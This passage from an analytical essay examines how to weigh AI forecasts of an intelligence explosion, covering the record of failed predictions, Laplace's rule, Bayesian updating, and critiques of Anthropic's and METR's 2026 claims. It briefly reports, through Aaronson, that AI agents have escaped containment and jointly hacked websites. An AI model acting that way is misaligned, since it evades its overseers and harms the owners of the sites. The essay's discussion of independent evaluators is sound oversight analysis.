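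*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed up with five detailed case studies, including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, Dreyfus's criticism and Kurzweil's forecasts. When Armstrong announced the paper, he said its main lessons were that experts are overconfident, that models are better than expert judgment, and that predictions of every type need more uncertainty. The last lesson also applies to people who are sure that nothing will happen.

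### How common was the early optimism?

Critics who argue from past failures assume that AI researchers have promised human-level machines more or less continuously. Muehlhauser (2016) checked this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers had often exaggerated it.

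The best evidence of what ordinary researchers believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years. So about three quarters expected it no earlier than 1992, and the largest group expected it after 2022. Under Armstrong's procedure, a survey like this counts as one prediction, the same as a remark by one enthusiast.

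The predictions nearly stopped after 1973. The search behind the collection found only three that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn one another about inflated expectations.

He also doubted that the collected predictions were representative. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the version he examined, 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors had assembled the original collection, and MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists. A search that began among machine learning researchers might have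 found very different forecasts. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one.

Forecasts outside AI have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts ten or more years ahead on many subjects and found it hard to learn much from them, often because they were too vague to score.

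Simon and Good did expect too much too soon. But the fact that a few famous researchers were wrong in the 1960s is a much weaker premise for skepticism than the claim that the field has always been wrong.

### Chess, Go and the wall

Some predictions by AI skeptics failed just as badly. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that digital computers would never play chess much better than they did then. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, and that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with those methods. But this defense doesn't work for chess, because Deep Blue won by searching through continuations, the method Dreyfus had thought hopeless.

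Other skeptics made better predictions by setting a deadline. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost to a computer in 1989.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter underestimated what a narrow program could do. His error also gives optimists a reason for caution, because when AI masters a task that seemed to require general intelligence, the task may have required less of it than people thought.

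After Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years. Even Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, less than two years later.

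In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that making neural networks larger would not make them reason reliably, and recommended combining them with older methods of manipulating symbols. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. Marcus could point out that today's mathematical systems combine the two approaches, with a language model writing a formal proof and a conventional program checking it. But the essay set no date and named no measure of progress, so both its critics and its defenders can find support in it.

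These examples are subject to the same selection bias as the failed optimistic predictions. People remember Hut's prediction because AlphaGo proved him wrong. Nobody keeps a list of the people who correctly doubted, in 1965, that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985. Roughly speaking, skeptics have so far been right to doubt the predicted dates for human-level AI, but in recent years they have often been wrong about what AI would do next.

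### The forecasting tournament of 2022

A fairer comparison requires people to put probabilities on the same events before knowing the outcomes. In 2022, 169 people did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known.

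| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

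Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have made all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

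Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, so the success of trend extrapolation counts mildly against predicting one, and equally against predicting that progress will suddenly stall.

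The tournament also compared participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So coming closest on the olympiad doesn't make someone an authority on superintelligence.

Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected a machine to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, machines could write the programs in 2021 but still couldn't fold laundry that well when the article appeared. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Language models then improved faster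 than most experts expected in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Skeptics who changed their minds

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is the most prominent former skeptic to say in autumn 2026 that he had been wrong. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *斯科特·阿伦森：从否认AI奇点到宣称“奇点已开始* (2026), recounts his 2009 online debate with Yudkowsky. Aaronson accepted that superhuman AI was possible, but said it might be a thousand or several thousand years away. He later decided that he had been wrong to assume the world would stay as it was and to put the whole burden of proof on people who predicted change.

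Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, now says that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He recalls that twenty years ago, he and his skeptical colleagues used to name the signs that would make them worry: AI agents escaping from containment and working together to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. He accuses other skeptics of a "shell game" in which they dismiss each achievement and say they will take notice at the next one.

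Aaronson is right to hold himself to a test he set in advance. But he and his colleagues chose those signs to show that AI was becoming powerful and dangerous, not that each model would speed up the development of the next. An AI could solve every Millennium Prize problem while the returns to AI research remained too low for AI progress to accelerate.

By November he had become wary of long timetables in general. When someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. He writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he woke up the next day to the news of Alpöge's proof.

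Many mathematicians revised their expectations in October, after OpenAI released its hundreds of solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their comments. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu had expected this to happen about a year later. He also noticed that some people still said the problems solved in their own fields weren't very important.

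Marcus changed his mind much less. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He thinks current AI could not have done it alone. This is a reasonable objection to treating the proof as a sign that human-level general intelligence has arrived, but it doesn't apply to the 3-SAT algorithm, whose core Claude found without human input.

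Most of these revisions are about what AI can do, especially in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast for AI research itself because of the same results. Williams defends a middle position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that progress has been rapid and doubts only the predicted speed and scale of what follows. He thinks none of the skeptical arguments is decisive.

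### Seventy years without success

Even without studying any particular prediction, a skeptic could say that something which hasn't happened in seventy years of trying is unlikely to happen next year. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns this into a number. It works as follows:

1. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p.
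2. Before the first trial, consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely.
3. After n failures, high values of p have become much less likely. Averaging over the values that remain gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next trial.
4. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 gives 70 failures. The chance of human-level AI is then 1/72, or 1.4 percent, in the next year and 5/76, or 6.6 percent, in the next five years.

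The estimate depends heavily on the starting point but hardly at all on the length of a trial. If each day is a trial, there have been about 25,600 failures, and the chance for the next five years is 6.7 percent.

| The count starts with | Failed years | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace's notes on a mechanical computer, 1843 | 183 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| The Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
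| The breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 25% |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 9.1% | 33% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 16.7% | 50% |

Each starting point uses a different reference class, the set of past cases that a new case is compared with. Someone who starts in 1956 treats Eurisko's time as a fair trial of whether AI can succeed today, while someone who starts in 2017 thinks only attempts with current methods are relevant. The later rows partly reflect how few trials there have been, so they are not more scientific than the earlier ones. After no trials at all, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have given a more optimistic forecast than Simon's.

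A more skeptical starting assumption fixes this. If we assume the chance for the first year was 1 percent, the same method gives about 0.6 percent for the next year and 2.9 percent for the next five years.

Years may also be the wrong unit. AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1970, so perhaps each unit of research effort should count as a trial. If the next five years bring as much effort as all the years before them, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success. If cumulative effort instead keeps tripling every year, the next five years will contain 242 times as much as the whole past, and the rule gives more than 99 percent. That last figure is absurd as a forecast, because more effort doesn't guarantee success. The rule can't settle the dispute, because its answer ranges from 3 to 99 percent depending on how someone counts trials.

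These figures also depend on the choice of event, which in every case is human-level AI. An intelligence explosion would require at least one more condition, that the feedback is strong enough, so it must be less likely than the AI needed to start it.

### When a false alarm is evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

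New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years is 10 percent, and a forecaster warns that one is coming. She might be careful, warning 90 percent of the time when an explosion is coming and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, or she might be an alarmist who always warns. If the two are equally likely, the chance that she would warn is 95 percent if an explosion is coming and 55 percent if it isn't. Her warning therefore raises the probability of an explosion from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

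Now suppose she has given one false alarm before. An alarmist was certain to give one, while a careful forecaster had only a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that she is careful falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, and her new warning raises the probability of an explosion to only 10.7 percent. After many false alarms, a new warning would leave it at almost exactly 10 percent.

But they would never push it below 10 percent. Her bad record is a reason to ignore her, but not to believe the opposite of what she says.

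A failed prediction is evidence about the event itself when it tests an idea that other forecasts share. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, because he expected them to have enough processing power by then. Suppose someone gave a 50 percent chance to the theory that processing power is all that matters. They thought humanlike computers had an 80 percent chance of arriving by the time the power was available if the theory was true, and a 10 percent chance if it was false. If the power arrives but humanlike computers don't, the probability of the theory drops to 18 percent. Every other forecast based on the theory also becomes less credible, whoever made it.

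Counting each failed prediction separately can exaggerate the evidence. Between 1959 and 1970, Good gave four different dates for his machine, ranging from 1978 to the end of the century. All four reflected one person's belief, so their failures were not independent tests of whether such a machine was near.

A long wait without success can also make someone less confident that human-level AI will ever arrive, but slightly more inclined to expect it soon. Someone in 1956 might have given it a 50 percent chance of arriving within a century, spread evenly so that each decade had a 5 percent chance. After seven decades without it, the remaining three have 15 percentage points between them, against 50 for no AI within the century. The chance that it will arrive within the century has therefore fallen from 50 to 23 percent, but the chance that it will arrive in the next decade has risen from 5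 to 7.7 percent, because the earlier decades have been ruled out.

### The record compared with direct evidence

The record of failed predictions is most useful when there is little other evidence. In 1965, nobody could measure how much a program helped its designers, so earlier disappointments would have been some of the best evidence available. In 2026 there are measurements of what AI adds to AI research, and Bayes' rule can combine them with the record. The table below takes three of the five-year probabilities given by Laplace's rule and updates them on evidence of different strengths.

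| How many times likelier the evidence is if the forecast is true | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 6.6% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | 12% | 40% |
| 10 times | 21% | 41% | 77% |
| 100 times | 73% | 88% | 97% |

With weak evidence, the choice of reference class still makes an eightfold difference. With very strong evidence, it hardly matters.

METR looked directly at whether AI speeds up research at Anthropic, so the failed predictions of the 1960s are irrelevant to that question. They are slightly more relevant to whether AI will soon do nearly all AI research, because the last tasks to be automated may again be the hardest.

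They matter most for the intelligence explosion. Anthropic's doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a temporary speedup. If the acceleration were, say, twice as likely if an explosion were coming as if it were not, the first row of the table would apply, and someone who started with a low probability should still have a fairly low one. But a skeptic who keeps the original 6.6 percent is assuming that the 2026 measurements provide no evidence, and needs to justify that assumption.

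The reasons past predictions failed deserve more weight than the number that failed. Simon and Newell assumed that the unsolved problems resembled the solved ones. If the forecasters of 2026 are assuming the same, that would be a good objection to their dates even if no earlier prediction about AI had failed.

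## Judging the claims without judging motives

Much of the reaction to Anthropic's June 2026 essay concerned the company's motives for writing it. Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call for a possible slowdown was genuine. He told Scientific American that he had read the blog posts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl's remark about a "hype train" was also about motives. The magazine noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and that investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion.

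Even if all of this is accurate, it doesn't show whether AI will soon design its own successors. To judge that, readers need methods that give the same answer no matter who makes the claim.

### Accusations against both sides

Techzine, a technology news site, made a fuller version of the charge. It argued that if the fears Anthropic and OpenAI express are well founded, the companies are speeding toward the danger. If not, it said, the fears mostly raise the technology's profile with the public, including investors who will soon be able to buy shares. Techzine also accused Anthropic of trying to steer policy to make it hard for new competitors to enter the market.

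Skeptics face accusations too, such as Scott Aaronson's charge of a "shell game". One professor described an audience that rewards doubt, saying that academics seem uninformed if they don't criticize. Professional pride would explain why some mathematicians played down the problems that AI had solved in their own fields, though some of those problems may really have been unimportant.

Some skeptics have also publicly committed themselves to their view. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. An intelligence explosion that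 year would count against the book's argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

### When an interest matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from announcing that Claude had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, but other people could examine the algorithm and judge the claim without considering Anthropic's motives.

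Interests matter when people can't check the evidence and have to rely on someone's word. Suppose a company would report a speed-up in 90 percent of cases where its research had sped up, and in 60 percent of cases where it hadn't. Its report would then multiply the odds of a real speed-up by only 1.5. Suppose the company would also admit that a figure was exaggerated in 30 percent of cases where it was, and in 3 percent of cases where it wasn't. That admission would multiply the odds of exaggeration by ten. So when Anthropic wrote that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, that caveat deserved more trust than the claim of a speed-up.

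A company with a stake in a claim can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing what to publish and where. In July 2026, OpenAI said in a launch video that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes the model and its tests, doesn't mention this. The claim may well be true, but it is hard to assess without documentation. A securities filing is usually better evidence than a video or a blog post, because investors can sue over material misstatements in it.

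Interests also rarely favor only one position. A warning that AI may soon improve itself suggests to investors that Anthropic's technology is powerful, and to regulators that it is dangerous. New rules could cost Anthropic money or, as Techzine suspects, protect it from smaller competitors. In April, Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws. The decision made the model look impressive, but it also meant that Anthropic gave up sales.

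This makes it easy to find a motive for almost any statement. If Anthropic reports fast progress, critics can say it wants to impress investors before its share sale, which was due on November 19 according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*. They can also say it wants to avoid regulation if it reports slow progress. Because critics can find a motive just as easily for either report, finding one is no reason to disbelieve the report.

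The marketing explanation also doesn't apply to many people who take self-improvement seriously. Williams, although skeptical himself, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records who don't work for the companies.

### Four checks

The following checks work for companies and critics alike:

1. Restate the claim with a date and a measure.
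2. Ask what result would count against it.
3. Separate the evidence that anyone can check from the evidence that people have to take on trust.
4. Look for a test that both sides accepted before they knew the result.

Restating a claim usually means adding something the speaker left out. In their study of podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that 76 percent of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated 95 percent of their forecasts openly but left about 40 percent of their definitions and a third of their causal claims implicit. This fits the dispute over self-improvement, where people often agree on a date without agreeing on what should happen by then. Koçak and colleagues identified these gaps without making any claims about why people argue as they do.

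News reports can also broaden a claim. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks and had a wide range of uncertainty. Riedl's "hype train" fails this check because it contains nothing to date or measure.

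Giansiracusa did make a prediction that events could refute. "Zero chance there will be a slowdown," he said, adding that Elon Musk would never agree to one. But he gave no date, and "slowdown" is ambiguous. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). He was wrong within four months if any slowing counts, but he has been right so far if he meant a joint slowdown by all the leading companies, which is what Anthropic had proposed. The joint version is the fairer reading, but "zero" is still too strong, because someone who literally gave an event no chance could never change their mind, whatever the evidence.

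A writer at Redwood Research handled a similar problem better. The writer doubted that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, but said in advance that they would expect powerful AI much sooner if they came to believe it. Readers therefore know which measurement would change the forecast.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its alternative, which is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

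This arrangement reduces how much readers have to trust the company, but it requires them to trust the evaluator. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. It used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says METR is not independent because it accepts tokens, which are worth money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

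Most of these are good reasons not to treat METR like a bank regulator. They don't show that its findings are wrong, and METR has repeatedly published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic. In May it wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have said neither. But an evaluator could be strict about small matters and lenient about large ones, and readers couldn't tell that from its conclusions alone.

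Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, so she has an interest in how people see evaluators, but that doesn't make her argument any weaker.

METR's November assessment falls well short of this standard because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, the reviewers also tried to mark every conclusion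 that non-public evidence had influenced.

Such markings let readers trust some parts of an assessment more than others. Anyone can reanalyze the benchmark trend, as one LessWrong user did by fitting a different curve to METR's graph. But outsiders can't reanalyze the hidden evidence behind METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

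### Researchers who say what they expected to find

In the shadow evaluation, AI agents failed to write publishable papers, as some of its organizers would have predicted. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking imminent, runaway self-improvement unlikely. They also say where this view could have influenced the study, including the choice of papers and the reading of the agents' logs.

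The core team attributed some of the agents' failures to a lack of creativity, but some co-authors thought the agents had reasoned badly or become locked into an early idea. The label affects what people expect next, because getting locked into an early idea sounds easier to fix than a lack of creativity.

Disclosing a bias helps readers look for its effects, but doesn't remove it. As further precautions, the team included co-authors with different expectations, ran practice rounds to improve the agents' software, and recorded colleagues' predictions beforehand. It also published the graders' reviews and most other materials, but not the logs or the agent's paper from the experiment whose original paper was not yet public. According to the list of contributions, one core team member who reviewed the agents' work was also an author of one of the original papers, which is another possible source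 of bias.

The study's funding is a good test of whether money determines conclusions. Coefficient Giving, the charity that Gyges cites as a link between METR and Anthropic, also helped pay for the shadow evaluation, and OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The study therefore had support connected to two AI companies, yet it casts doubt on their forecasts. Anyone who distrusts METR because of Coefficient Giving would have to distrust the skeptics' best experiment for the same reason.

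### Tests that opponents agree on

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists three debates between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams. It says their main disagreement is about a single event, a self-improvement loop. AI Futures Project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and thinks it would make most of the skeptics' arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant.

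In late 2025 Kapoor and others from the two sides wrote an essay together in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be mostly an ordinary tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrived, if it ever did. They also expected models to score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks by 2028, but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

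These forecasts can be proven wrong, which makes them better than most. But both sides made them, so the outcome can't show which side understands AI better. To find that out, the two sides have to find an event to which they assign different probabilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil came closer to this in November 2026, when they discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did. Either result would only slightly favor one of them, so it wouldn't refute the other's whole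 way of thinking.

Their forecasts for 2027 may be more useful because people can check them sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the video-game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do neither by the end of 2027, even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, will have expected too much.

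Working together seldom produces agreement. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of experts on both sides of the AI risk debate spent months in structured discussion but hardly converged. Still, a test can be fair even if its designers still disagree. Two thirds of the colleagues surveyed about the shadow evaluation said a failure might be due to the agents' software rather than the models. A believer who had helped choose that software would find the result harder to dismiss. Kirgis and colleagues have invited opponents to help design the next round.

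### A company's claim: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This compares Anthropic's speed that summer with what it would have been without AI, so the claim has a date and a measure. A good estimate above two would count against it. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so every figure depends partly on judgment.

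The public and private evidence differ in this case. Brinsa describes what METR found in the version of the report that Anthropic did not publish.

| Source | Estimate of how much AI sped up research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic's private version | Just under 2, and more likely lower than higher, though exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
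| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic in October | About 1.7 |

None of these estimates is above two, so the public claim was probably true. But "not yet" suggests a clear gap, and Anthropic privately thought there might be none. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic did say in the public report that it had become less confident. According to Benzinga, it explained that its most concrete tests no longer captured all of the models' improvement.

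Nobody agreed on a test in advance. METR's review comes closest to one, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's data. A randomized comparison of teams would be a stronger check.

Anthropic's interests don't help much in judging the claim. A low figure keeps the company further below a threshold in its own safety policy, while a high one might have excited investors before the share sale. The wording was too confident whether or not either interest mattered.

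### A skeptic's claim: "No evidence has emerged"

Techzine's article on Anthropic's June essay accused the company of self-interest, but it also made a factual claim that deserves an answer: "No evidence has emerged of Transformer-based AI models iterating upon themselves." In support, it noted that people had invented the most important recent improvements, including reasoning, the software that turns models into agents, and methods for looking up documents before answering.

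The claim has a date (June 2026) but no measure, and "iterating upon themselves" can mean several things. If the phrase means designing and training a better successor without people, the claim was true in June and was still true in the autumn. Anthropic had said the same in its essay, so the claim and the essay don't conflict on this reading.

If any improvement by an AI to its own system counts, the claim was false when Techzine made it, because AlphaEvolve had already improved part of its own model's training. Kirgis and colleagues also list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and the system keeps or discards the modified agents based on their scores on programming tests. People designed both systems, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process stayed fixed, but its agents did change themselves.

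A third reading, that AI was not yet helping to produce better models noticeably sooner, matters more for the forecasts of 2026. Techzine's list of human inventions supports this reading only weakly, because AI can speed up the engineering while people have the ideas. In November, METR reported an acceleration caused by AI at Anthropic, which would count against the claim. The acceleration is fairly well supported, but the case for AI's part in it depends on the redacted evidence. The third reading is therefore probably out of date, though outsiders can't be certain.

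The claim was more reasonable in June, when little of this evidence was public. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that people would have seen evidence if the claim were true. Suppose someone gave a 50 percent chance that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, and thought outsiders would have had a 30 percent chance of noticing if it were, because most of the relevant data was inside the company. Seeing nothing should then have lowered their estimate only to 41 percent.

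Techzine ended by advising people to wait for evidence or telltale signs, but didn't say which signs would be enough. Nathan Lambert's doubts are easier to test, because they imply that new models won't keep arriving faster and faster unless companies' resources grow to match.
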